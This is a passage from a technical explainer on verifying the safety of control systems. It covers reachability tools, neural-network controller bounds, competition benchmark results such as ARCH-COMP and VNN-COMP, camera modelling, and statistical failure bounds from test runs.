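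Bak, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*, avoid computing that matrix. Their largest problem is a block of material, divided into a mesh of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 points, with a heated region at one corner. The question is how hot the centre gets. Three features of the problem make it tractable:

- The start set has one dimension. The whole heated region has the same unknown temperature, between 0.9 and 1.1, and everything else starts at 0.
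- The safety question concerns one number, the temperature at the centre.
- The matrix $A$ is symmetric and almost empty, with about seven nonzero entries in each row, because each mesh point exchanges heat only with its neighbours.

The column $E$ describes how the initial state can vary, and the row $C$ picks out the centre. The safety check then needs only $C e^{At} E$, a single number at each time step, and one simulation of the system gives this number for all 1,000 steps. For a starting vector $v$, the simulation approximates $e^{At}v$ by combining the vectors $v, Av, A^2v, \dots$, which takes only multiplications by the sparse matrix $A$. Because $A$ is symmetric, the program can discard old vectors instead of storing all 5,932 of them, which would take about 46 terabytes. The paper gives the run time as about 30 hours in one place and 13 hours 26 minutes in another.

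The start set does not have to be this thin if the safety condition involves few enough quantities. Bak and colleagues also analysed 2.7 million copies of a 28-variable helicopter model, each with eight uncertain variables, in 79 minutes. The safety condition was a limit on one average over all the helicopters. The number of uncertain starting directions multiplied by the number of quantities in the safety condition has to stay small.

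These results are weaker than a proof because the program is not strictly sound. It checks the system only at discrete times and uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic with an error tolerance. Bak and colleagues argue that methods with guaranteed arithmetic would be infeasible for systems of this size.

General-purpose tools handle smaller but still very large systems. In ARCH-COMP's report on linear dynamics (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026), the tool CORA took about 20 minutes on a heat problem with 125,000 variables. Neither of the two competing tools solved the million-variable version. CORA also took 27 seconds on a randomly generated system with 5,000 variables and time-varying inputs. That result may be a better guide to everyday use, because the organisers generated the system on the evaluation server and the developers could not tune their tools to it.

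### When the error feeds on itself

In a nonlinear system, the effects of different starts and disturbances can't be computed separately and then added, so the tool can't keep a running sum for each. It has to linearise again at every step, and for a smooth system the linearisation error grows roughly with the square of the set's width. A wide set therefore gets a large error bound, which makes the next set wider and its error bound larger.

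The pendulum shows how abruptly this can happen. Suppose it can start anywhere between $-r$ and $r$, and the tool linearises at 0. The linear part pulls the ends of the interval inward at a rate of $r$. Once $r$ exceeds $\pi/2$, the error bound pushes them outward at a rate of $r^2/2$, so in the limit of small time steps

$$\dot r = -r + \tfrac12 r^2.$$

The two rates balance at $r = 2$. If the computed set's half-width starts at 1.9, it shrinks to less than 1 within three seconds. If it starts at 2.1, it grows and becomes infinite just after three seconds. The real pendulum sinks towards the bottom in both cases, and the true half-width in the second case is only 0.17 after three seconds.

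Competition results show the same pattern. The Laub-Loomis benchmark, a seven-variable model of enzyme activity, has start boxes of three sizes. In ARCH-COMP's report on nonlinear dynamics, Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026) list the width of the final interval for the safety-relevant variable. When the start box becomes ten times as wide, the tool JuliaReach's interval also grows about tenfold, from 0.003 to 0.031. DynIbex's interval grows about 200-fold, from 0.01 to 2.07, and its computing time rises from 12 seconds to half an hour. If both tools are sound, the true interval is no wider than 0.031, so at least 98 percent of the width of DynIbex's interval is overapproximation.

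The number of variables matters much less than this. *ARCH-COMP18 Category Report* (Immler, Althoff and colleagues, 2018) includes the running example's quadrotor with the same twelve variables and start box, but with three simple feedback laws in place of the neural network. Five tools computed its reachable sets in 1.5 to 30 seconds, although a grid over twelve variables would be too large to store.

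This benchmark is easier than its nonlinear equations make it look. The three angles and their rates start at zero, and feedback laws that aim for zero roll and pitch keep them there. Every nonlinear term involves at least one of these six variables, so the system is linear along every possible trajectory, and the altitude depends on just two variables. A controller that tilts the drone would bring the nonlinear terms back.

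### Splitting the start set

Since the error grows with the square of the width, cutting a set in half reduces the error bound to about a quarter. For the pendulum that started between −2.1 and 2.1, one split is enough to make both computed sets shrink towards zero. Linearising the dynamics separately at the midpoint of each half reduces the initial error bound from 2.2 to 0.55.

Some tools determine when to split a set during the computation. SymReach, as Immler and colleagues describe it, starts with a guessed error bound and checks it as in the third step above. If the check fails, the tool cuts the set in two and repeats the step for each half.

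The price depends on how many variables need cutting. Cutting each of $n$ variables into $k$ pieces produces $k^n$ boxes.

| Pieces per variable | Error bound relative to no splitting | Boxes, 6 variables | Boxes, 12 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 1/4 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 4 | about 1/16 | 4,096 | 17 million |
| 10 | about 1/100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

The same exponential growth makes the grid impractical, although here it starts later because a box can be much larger than a grid cell. The quadrotor's start box has six free variables, so the six-variable column applies if the tool splits only at the start. Splitting later takes more computation because by then the angles may also have a range of values.

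Well-chosen cuts can keep the number of pieces far below $k^n$. A benchmark of two coupled oscillators has five variables, one of them an unknown constant that makes the system strongly nonlinear. CORA completed it with 13 pieces, whereas cutting every variable into 13 would have produced 371,293. CORA's developers also had to place two artificial boundaries across the flow by hand, because the computed set would otherwise have grown explosively. Ariadne needed very many splits to guarantee convergence and did not finish in a reasonable time.

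### Mode switches

Many controllers switch between *modes*. A drone, for example, might climb under one control law and hover under another. A *hybrid automaton* models such a system as a finite list of modes, each with its own differential equations. The *guard* of a switch is the set of states in which the switch can happen.

Unlike a single trajectory, a set takes time to cross a guard. If it overlaps the guard for 20 time steps, each step produces a separate initial set for the next mode. A second switch of the same kind produces 400 sets, and a third produces 8,000. The usual remedy is *clustering*, which encloses all the sets that cross a guard in one larger set. This stops the multiplication but causes wrapping, and in a nonlinear mode the larger set also increases the linearisation error.

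Switching is expensive even for a small linear system. Althoff, Carraro and colleagues report on a spacecraft approaching a station, modelled with four linear state variables, that may have to abort its approach. CORA's computing time depends on how precisely the model fixes the moment of the abort:

| When the abort can happen | CORA's time |
|---|---|
| at minute 120 exactly | 11 seconds |
| between minutes 120 and 125 | 17 seconds |
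| between minutes 120 and 145 | 27 seconds |
| at any time from minute 0 to 240 | 239 seconds |

JuliaReach needed about one second for the first case and has no result for the last. It took only a tenth of a second on a braking system that switches 1,001 times, because a clock determines when each switch happens. Uncertainty about when a switch will occur adds much more difficulty than the number of switches.

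Exhaustive analysis has the most to offer over random simulation when a system switches between modes. Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated a three-variable system with four modes from 5,000 random starts, and only six runs entered one particular mode. They also mention more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a violation that a more exhaustive search found quite easily.

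### What undecidability rules out

No algorithm can always determine, in finite time, whether an arbitrary hybrid automaton can reach a given unsafe set. Chen and Sankaranarayanan cite a proof by Asarin, Maler and Pnueli that this problem is undecidable even for systems with three variables that move at a constant velocity within each region of the state space. It is also undecidable for nonlinear systems without switching. Reachability is decidable for some restricted classes of hybrid automata, but the restrictions exclude most systems that engineers want to check.

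Any sound tool that always finishes must therefore fail to prove some safe systems safe. The proofs it does produce are still valid, and the theorem does not imply that it will fail on a particular drone. For a continuous system over a bounded horizon, Althoff and colleagues note that shorter steps and smaller pieces can in principle make the approximation arbitrarily precise. If the true reachable set keeps some distance from the unsafe states, enough refinement will therefore prove the system safe. The practical obstacle is the number of pieces, which would remain a problem even if reachability were decidable.

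### Nonlinear systems in the 2026 competition

Six tools took part in the nonlinear category of ARCH-COMP 2026, and four of them propagate sets. Their times in seconds are listed below. A dash means the tool produced no result.

| Benchmark | State variables | Ariadne | CORA | DynIbex | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey, with mode switches | 2 | 81 | 9.6 | 21 | 1.6 |
| Chemical reaction, hardest setting | 3 | 594 | 310 | 6,432 | 217 |
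| Spacecraft rendezvous, with mode switches | 4 | – | 37 | 141 | 61 |
| Coupled oscillators | 5 | – | 571 | 1,028 | 0.4 |
| Enzyme model, largest start box | 7 | 299 | 248 | 1,820 | 0.9 |
| Car following a planned path | 10 | – | 152 | 573 | 32 |
| Power grid after a fault | 15, plus 27 algebraic equations | – | 299 | – | – |

The times do not rise steadily with dimension. The chemical reaction has only three variables and starts from a single known point, but parts of it run millions of times faster than others, so the tools needed between about 26,000 and 320,000 time steps. The power grid has the most variables. Its start box is narrow, with angles known to within 0.01 radians, but only CORA finished, after its developers used their knowledge of the grid to split it into two parts for the error calculation. DynIbex covered half a second of the required five.

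The other two tools don't propagate sets, and on some problems they are much faster. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, took 0.2 seconds to prove that the three concentrations in the chemical reaction always have the same sum, which the set-propagation tools took minutes or hours to enclose. PRoTECT looks for a *barrier certificate*, a function whose zero level no trajectory can cross from the safe side. It found one for the enzyme model in 4.4 seconds, which proves safety for all time instead of only the required 20 time units. However, PRoTECT produced no result on five of the seven benchmarks, and KeYmaera X handled only the first 0.1 time units of a simplified enzyme model.

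Failures of set propagation are usually easy to see, because the sets grow and the tool can't confirm the claim. It is harder to notice when a tool has verified a changed version of the problem. In the car benchmark, the disturbances to steering and acceleration may vary arbitrarily over time. JuliaReach doesn't support that, so its developers modelled each disturbance as an unknown constant. The results list the benchmark as verified for JuliaReach, CORA and DynIbex, but in its 32 seconds JuliaReach verified a weaker claim that doesn't cover a disturbance that pushes the car left and then right.

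## Adding a neural-network controller and cameras

When a neural network controls the quadrotor, the tool must also compute, at every update, a set that contains every command the network could issue from the states the drone can be in. This is possible in principle because the network is an explicit formula. A camera is harder to handle because nobody has a formula for the images it will produce.

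### From one neuron to a whole network

A hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, $z$, and applies an *activation function* to it. The most common one is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Here is a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

As $x$ rises, the output stays at 0 until $x = -1$, then climbs to 2 at $x = 1$ and stays there. For $x$ in $[-2, 2]$, the true range of outputs is $[0, 2]$.

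Interval arithmetic gives $[0, 3]$ for the first neuron and $[0, 1]$ for the second, and so $[-1, 3]$ for the difference, which is twice the true width. The calculation allows the first neuron to be at its highest while the second is at its lowest, which no single value of $x$ can produce.

*Linear relaxation* keeps track of $x$ by enclosing each activation between two straight lines. If $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

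$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l} \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \in [0, 1].$$

A neuron whose sum cannot change sign needs no relaxation, because ReLU is then exactly linear. To bound $y$ from above, we take the upper line for the first neuron and the lower line for the second, which enters with a minus sign:

$$y \le 0.75\,(x + 2) - \alpha\,(x - 1).$$

With $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$, the right-hand side can reach 3, which is no better than the interval bound. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the $x$ cancels and the upper bound is 2.25. The same steps give a lower bound of −0.25.

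Deep networks need the same calculation many times over. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, build on a widely used method called CROWN, which works backward from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, replaces each activation with its upper or lower line according to the sign of its weight, and rewrites the result in terms of the layer before. It continues until only the input is left:

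$$\underline{W}x + \underline{b} \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; \overline{W}x + \overline{b}.$$

A linear function is largest at a corner of the input box, so the final bound takes almost no computation. The tool must first compute $l$ and $u$ for every neuron, which it does layer by layer, treating each hidden layer in turn as if it were the output.

*Branch and bound* closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. In the small network, the second neuron switches on at $x = 1$. Below that point its output is zero, so $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$, which lies in $[0, 2]$. Above it, both neurons are linear and $y$ is exactly 2. One split therefore recovers the true range. A verifier splits only the cases that its bounds leave undecided, so a proof that $y \le 2.5$ would need no split.

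The quadrotor's network uses the *sigmoid*, a smooth S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Lines can enclose a sigmoid too, but no piece of it is exactly straight, so splitting narrows the gap between the lines and the curve but never closes it.

### Why no verifier is fast on every network

A ReLU network with 192 hidden neurons, as many as the quadrotor's, can have up to $2^{192}$ (about $6 \times 10^{57}$) combinations of neurons switched on and off. Good bounds usually eliminate nearly all of them. But Sasaki and colleagues cite a proof that verifying ReLU networks is *NP-complete*, which means that an algorithm that was fast on every network could be used to solve a large class of hard problems quickly.

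A benchmark from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verifying networks in isolation, illustrates the connection by turning logic puzzles into networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "$p$ or $q$ or not $r$", and solving it means deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. This problem, 3-SAT, is itself NP-complete. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and a single hidden layer with one neuron per clause and two per variable.

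The following construction has that size. For inputs of 0 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(r - p - q)$ is 1 if the clause above is false and 0 if it is true. Let $y_1$ be 1 minus the sum of these terms over all clauses, so that $y_1 \ge 1$ only if every clause holds. To rule out fractions, let $y_2$ be the sum of $\mathrm{ReLU}(p) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2p - 1)$ over all variables. Each term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. An input with $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$ exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

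Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether any input violates the property. If one is found, running the network on it confirms the violation. Proving that no such input exists is the opposite problem, and no fast general method is known for that either.

NP-completeness is a worst-case result, so it is a poor reason to expect verification to fail on a particular controller. Four tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100 of these puzzle networks, which have up to 100 variables.

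### The error comes back at the next update

In a closed loop, the tool bounds the network's commands over the current set of states, holds them constant, and propagates the set through the drone's equations until the next update. The resulting set, including its overapproximation, is the network's next input. A wider set leaves more neurons undecided and puts the enclosing lines further apart, which widens the range of commands and, in turn, the next set.

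How much this matters depends on whether the tool tracks which command goes with which state. Suppose a drone's height error $x$ starts in $[-1, 1]$ and each update changes it to $x + u$, where the network's command is $u = -x/2$. The true range halves at each update. A tool that keeps only the range of the command, $[-0.5, 0.5]$, adds the two intervals and gets $[-1.5, 1.5]$. After 50 updates, its computed range has a half-width of about 640 million, because it doesn't account for the fact that a drone that is too high gets a downward command.

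Now suppose the tool bounds the network by a line, $u = -x/2 + e$ with $|e| \le 0.05$. The half-width goes from 1 to 0.55, then to 0.325, and settles at 0.1. Each step adds relaxation error from the network, but the controller's correction keeps that error from building up.

Shen and Chou preserve this relation by making CROWN's upper and lower bounds share one slope. The network's output is then a linear function plus an interval, which is a simple Taylor model, so the set propagation can use it directly. They criticise earlier tools for converting the state to a box before bounding the network. In their test on a quadrotor's equations, an interval method from the tool immrax returned infinite sets in up to 95 percent of cases.

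### Twelve closed-loop benchmarks

Four tools took part in the 2026 neural-network category of ARCH-COMP, on twelve benchmarks with small controllers. The table gives the time in seconds for each successful proof from the full start set on ten benchmark problems. Brackets show the number of pieces where Sasaki and colleagues report a split, and a dash means no proof. The table omits immrax because that tool analyses the loop without the hold between updates.

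| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 (12) |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 (21) |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | – | 67 (225) | 825 (72) |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 412 | 135 (640) | – |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 | 22 (25) | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | – | – | – |
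| Cart-pole | 4 | – | – | – |
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 (1,024) | – |

CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, verified the quadrotor in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which combines Taylor models with linear bounds on the network, had to split the start set into $8 \times 8 \times 8 \times 2 = 1{,}024$ pieces and took about a hundred times as long. JuliaReach proved the claim only for starts within ±0.004 instead of ±0.4. This range is a hundredth as wide in each of the six free variables, so it covers only $10^{-12}$ of the start set's volume. Covering the whole set with pieces of that size, at about ten seconds each, would take some 300,000 years, though somewhat larger pieces might also work.

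The number of pieces stayed manageable for CROWN-Reach because only four of the six free variables needed splitting. If all twelve variables had each needed splitting into eight, there would have been $8^{12}$ pieces, or about $7 \times 10^{10}$. At CROWN-Reach's average of 3.4 seconds per piece, the proof would have taken more than 7,000 years.

Yet the unsolved problems in the table have four state variables. In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft must obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. The dynamics are linear and there are only 40 updates. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit, while CORA's developers report that the set they compute explodes over time even though simulations look stable.

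Another possible reason is that the fastest allowed start is close to the speed limit. Its speed is $0.28\sqrt{2} \approx 0.396$, and the limit at the closest allowed starting distance is about 0.403. A tool that overestimates the speed by 2 percent there fails before the spacecraft has moved. JuliaReach verified the benchmark after its developers halved the range of starting velocities, which greatly widens this margin. Halving the range also gives the network a smaller set to process, so the result doesn't show which cause matters most.

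The cart-pole controller updates every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in the ten seconds that the claim covers, and must bring the position, angle and angular velocity to within 0.001 of zero. CORA proved this after its developers shrank each side of the start box to 40 percent of its original length, which left 2.6 percent of the volume. The results list the benchmark as verified, with an asterisk, so a reader who overlooks the asterisk could think that CORA verified the full start box.

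In the navigation benchmark, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. The benchmark includes two controllers of the same size that do the same job, but the developers trained one on whole sets of states instead of single states. CORA verified the set-trained controller about 180 times faster than the other, and JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained one. An engineer who can still retrain a controller may gain more from retraining it than from a better verification tool. Shen and Chou similarly add a training penalty for large computed sets, and report much tighter sets with only a slight loss of accuracy.

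The other twelve-state system in the competition, an airplane, was quick to settle because its controller is unsafe. JuliaReach refuted the safety claim in two seconds, starting from the highest allowed value of every variable. Across the benchmarks, difficulty depends on the safety margin, the number of updates, the width of the start set and how the network was trained, and the number of state variables alone does not predict it well.

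The VerticalCAS results also need care because the tools checked an easier version of the benchmark. VerticalCAS advises a pilot how to avoid another aircraft, and its claim covers every acceleration the pilot might choose in response. The pilot has up to three options each second for ten seconds, which gives up to 59,049 sequences. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach considered only one option at each step. All three tools analyzed the case where the pilot always picks the middle option, and CORA and CROWN-Reach also analyzed the case where the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together. Even that second case doesn't cover every sequence, since an acceleration that looks harmless now may lead to worse advice later.

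Progress on these problems has been slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) reports results for five tools on the same twelve benchmarks. The four tools that returned in 2026 verified and refuted essentially the same instances as in 2025. The main change was speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Larger networks, and a swarm with 72 state variables

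Network size alone is a much smaller obstacle than these results might suggest. The best tool at VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 percent of the regular track's instances (3,164 of 3,373), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. Nearly a third of the instances involve small sentence classifiers, and it solved all of those. It solved 91 percent of the remaining instances.

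The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 15,000 times as many as the quadrotor's controller. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 instances, which test whether changes to selected pixels, from a single pixel to all 150,528 values in the image, can alter the classification.

The benchmark where the best tool did worst had 60 instances on image classifiers trained to be robust. α,β-CROWN solved 63 percent of them, but the benchmark's proposer had chosen them for their difficulty. Out of 60,000 properties tested on the same networks, the tool had failed to solve only 5 percent within 1,000 seconds.

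Such proofs are easier than closed-loop ones because they need one pass through the network and usually concern a small region around a known input. A closed-loop proof needs a pass at every control update, over whatever set the previous update produced. The results from the two competitions are therefore compatible, because a tool can bound the output of a huge network once and still fail to maintain useful bounds on a small one after a few hundred updates.

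The competition also shows that the reliability of a tool's verdict depends on its code. Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. They list none for Vibecheck, the runner-up, which solved 3,108 instances, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. SobolBox reports that a property holds if the outputs it has sampled and optimised stay within the limits. Its developer calls those results "high-confidence but unsound", so they belong with testing even though they appear in the same column as proofs. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

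The best recent evidence on dimension comes from Shen and Chou's tool, DiffReach, which runs on a graphics processor. In May 2026 they applied it to a swarm of six quadrotors that fly apart while spring-like forces pull each one towards the swarm's centre. The swarm has 72 state variables and 18 commands. Positions and velocities start with perturbations of 0.05, and the computation covers 100 steps of 0.02 seconds, or two seconds of flight.

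DiffReach took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor. Its sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in position as the range that 100,000 simulated runs reached. Those runs cannot leave the true reachable set, so if the computed sets are sound, they are on average at most 37 percent wider than the true ones.

This is a large advance in dimension, but the setting is easier than the competition's quadrotor problem, in which the quadrotor starts anywhere within ±0.4 and flies for five seconds. The swarm test also only compares widths and doesn't prove that the drones avoid anything. If they had to pass through a narrow gap, an extra 37 percent in width could be too much.

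A robot arm with ten joints gave a weaker result, even though it has fewer state variables (40). The test covered one second, with perturbations of ±0.1 radians per second in the joint velocities. The table compares the computed range of the arm's tip with the range reached in 100,000 runs.

| Method | Width in $x$ | Width in $y$ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 simulated runs | 0.48 | 0.63 | 1.09 s |
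| DiffReach, one piece | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.05 s |
| DiffReach, 512 pieces | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.39 s |

Without splitting, the sets are 1.8 and 2.0 times as wide as the sampled ranges. Splitting lowers these ratios to about 1.5 and 1.4. Each joint in the arm moves everything beyond it, so errors near the base affect the whole arm, while the quadrotors influence one another only through the centre of the swarm.

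Long horizons remain difficult even for one drone. Shen and Chou extended their test of a quadrotor with a neural controller to five times its original length, and 42 percent of the trajectories had infinite sets. Splitting the roll, pitch and yaw angles into a total of eight pieces reduced this to 24 percent. Among the sets that stayed finite, the median volume at the longest horizon was 6.2 times the sampled volume with splitting and 18.6 times without. Both ratios make the method look better than it is because they leave out the trajectories on which it failed.

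### No equation for the camera

A camera adds another link to the loop, which *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) writes as

$$x_{k+1} = D\big(x_k,\; C(P(x_k, e_k))\big).$$

Here $D$ is the dynamics, $C$ is the controller and $P$ is the camera, which turns the state $x_k$ and the surroundings $e_k$ into an image. Engineers can model $D$ and have every weight of $C$, but nobody has an equation for $P$ that covers weather, dirt on the lens, shadows and everything that might appear in front of the drone.

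The tools from VNN-COMP can bound $C$ over a set of images, but someone has to specify the set. Allowing every pixel to take any value would include all possible photographs, but also random noise and pictures of other places, for which the network might issue any command. The resulting set of commands would be too wide to prove anything. A collection of real photographs would be too small, because it contains only finitely many images.

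Drawing a small region around each photograph doesn't help much either. If the drone moves slightly, a dark edge in the image may shift by one pixel, turning a black pixel white. Robustness benchmarks typically allow each pixel to change by far less, such as 1/255 of the brightness range.

MetaRoom, another VNN-COMP benchmark, models camera motion directly. It uses dense point clouds of scanned rooms to calculate how far each pixel can vary as the camera moves. The best tools solved 99 of its 100 instances, but the movements are tiny, such as $10^{-5}$ metres forward or back, or $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$ degrees of rotation either way. Covering one metre of travel in steps of that size would take 50,000 proofs. Covering every combination of position along that metre and rotation within a ten-degree range would take a billion proofs, and these would apply only to one room in the lighting of the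 scan.

Physical models of cameras and laser scanners have a similar limitation. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) say these models are tractable but cannot capture the complexity of real sensing, such as laser beams reflecting off surfaces. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) makes the broader point that there is no established way to model the range of images a system may encounter in the real world.

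### Generated images as a stand-in

A *generative model* can replace the camera in the analysis. This neural network, $G(x, z)$, is trained on photographs to produce an image from the state $x$ and a few extra numbers $z$, which control factors such as lighting. Joining $G$ to the controller gives a single network whose inputs are $x$ and $z$. The images become values in a hidden layer, so the tool needs to handle only a few input dimensions.

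*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) introduced this approach for an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. The joined network has four inputs: the distance from the centre line, the heading error, and two values of $z$ between −0.8 and 0.8. The analysis proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway when it starts from any state in a large region. Networks of this size are now routine to verify. VNN-COMP 2026 included 60 instances based on the same controller, which test how closely simple linear formulas match it, and nine tools solved all of them.

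Such a proof covers every image that $G$ can produce for $z$ in the chosen range $Z$. It extends to the real aircraft if every real image is among them:

$$\{P(x, e) : e \in E\} \subseteq \{G(x, z) : z \in Z\} \quad \text{for every state } x,$$

where $E$ is the set of surroundings in which the aircraft may operate. Two extra numbers cannot describe every runway, so this condition will almost never hold exactly. A puddle or a parked vehicle that appeared in none of the training photographs may lie far outside what $G$ can draw.

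Allowing for the difference between real and generated images could in principle repair the argument. Suppose every real image lies within a distance $\rho$ of some generated image for the same state, and the controller has a *Lipschitz constant* $L$, which bounds how much its command can change per unit of change in the image. The commands for the two images then differ by at most $L\rho$, and the reachability analysis can treat that difference as a disturbance. With $L = 2$ and $\rho = 0.05$, the disturbance stays within ±0.1.

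The controller's weights give a bound on $L$, although it may be very loose. $\rho$ can only be estimated from a sample of photographs, because it depends on images that nobody has taken. The guarantee for the real aircraft would therefore be statistical even if every later step were proved. The 2021 work compares generators by *recall*, which in general measures how much of the real data a generator can reproduce. High recall is evidence that the generator's images resemble the photographs in the sample, but it doesn't bound the worst mismatch for images outside the sample.

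A generator can also get the state wrong. In another VNN-COMP benchmark, generators draw a vehicle at a requested distance ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The estimate must stay close to the requested distance. The two best tools each solved 20 of the 21 instances and found violating inputs for 12 of them. In those cases, either the generator drew the vehicle at the wrong distance or the second network misjudged it. If the generator was wrong, a braking controller that is safe on its images has been tested against the wrong distances.

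Stand-ins are more dependable for finding failures. If the analysis finds a trajectory that leaves the runway, engineers can recreate the scene and check how the controller responds to the real camera. Geng and colleagues consider the validity of generative models an open question. They replace the perception system with a bound on its error obtained by sampling, and don't model images.

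## Bounding the failure probability from test runs

A test flight uses the drone's real camera, so it needs no camera model. It also needs no grid or bounds on neurons. The testers run the closed loop, record whether the claim held, and repeat. Each run yields a single yes or no, so the number of runs needed to check a fixed claim doesn't depend on how many state variables the system has.

### From clean runs to a bound

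Suppose the violation probability is $V$ and the runs are i.i.d. The chance that all $N$ runs are clean is $(1-V)^N$. If $V$ is greater than $\varepsilon$, that chance is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon N}$. Setting the last expression equal to $\delta$ gives the zero-failure bound:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

If a system fails with probability greater than $\varepsilon$ on each run, its chance of completing $N \ge \ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ independent runs without a failure is less than $\delta$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 10^{-9}$, testers need about 20,700 runs without a failure, however many state variables the system has.

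| Clean runs needed | $\delta = 0.05$ | $\delta = 10^{-6}$ | $\delta = 10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | 300 | 1,382 | 2,073 |
| $\varepsilon = 0.001$ | 2,996 | 13,816 | 20,724 |
| $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ | 3.0 million | 13.8 million | 20.7 million |

Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra runs than tightening the bound $\varepsilon$ on the failure probability. Going from 95 percent confidence to a one-in-a-billion chance of being misled takes only seven times as many runs, while reducing $\varepsilon$ by a factor of a thousand takes a thousand times as many.

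For the benchmark quadrotor, 20,700 flights of five seconds would take 29 hours in the air, or very little time in a simulator. Sampling has little advantage here, since CORA proved the stronger claim, for every starting state, in 33 seconds. It is more attractive for a drone that steers by camera, or for any system without usable equations.

If some runs fail, the testers can still compute a bound. With $k$ failures in $N$ runs, they look for the largest failure probability that could plausibly have produced so few:

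$$\varepsilon = \max\Big\{ e : \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{N}{j} e^j (1-e)^{N-j} \ge \delta \Big\}.$$

This is the *binomial tail inversion*, which a computer can solve by bisection because the sum falls steadily as $e$ rises. With 20,700 runs and $\delta = 10^{-9}$, the bound is 0.0010 with no failures, 0.0012 with one, and 0.0021 with ten. Dietrich and colleagues call the bound virtually perfectly tight, so another formula could not give a much lower one from the same counts.

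Both bounds assume that the system stays the same throughout the test. If engineers repair the drone after a failure, they have a new system, and the earlier clean runs don't count towards its bound. They can start again with $N$ fresh runs, but each attempt gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck. After $K$ attempts, the chance that some bad version has passed can be as high as $K\delta$, which is a good reason to choose a tiny $\delta$. With $\delta = 10^{-9}$, $K\delta$ is still only one in a million after a thousand attempts, but with $\delta = 0.05$ it reaches 1 after twenty attempts and no longer guarantees anything.

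### Fitting a set and testing it

The requirement that the quadrotor end up in its altitude band is fixed, so engineers can use every run to test it. Sometimes, though, they want to know where the quadrotor can go, and they have to estimate the reachable set from the same supply of runs.

The *held-out* method divides the runs into two groups. It fits a set to the first group, then counts how many runs in the second group fall outside it and applies the binomial bound. The second group must play no part in the fitting. Dietrich and colleagues tried this on the six-state quadrotor with 3,000 runs in total and $\delta = 10^{-9}$, using sets made from three smooth bumps. These are some of the nine ways they divided the runs:

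| Runs for fitting | Runs for testing | Bound $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,990 | 0.765 |
| 100 | 2,900 | 0.120 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.019 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.031 |
| 2,990 | 10 | 0.874 |

With only ten runs for fitting, the set is too small and most new runs fall outside it. With only ten for testing, the set may be excellent but the test can't show it, because even if all ten runs stay inside the set, the bound on the failure probability is 0.874 at this level of confidence. The best bound was 0.019, with seven of the 2,000 test runs falling outside the set. Each split between fitting and testing took 35 to 50 seconds.

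Choosing the best of nine results after seeing them weakens the guarantee. The chance that at least one of the nine bounds is false is at most $9\delta$, so the confidence parameter for the chosen bound is $9 \times 10^{-9}$ instead of $10^{-9}$. The difference is negligible here, but with $\delta = 0.05$ the parameter would have risen to $0.45$.

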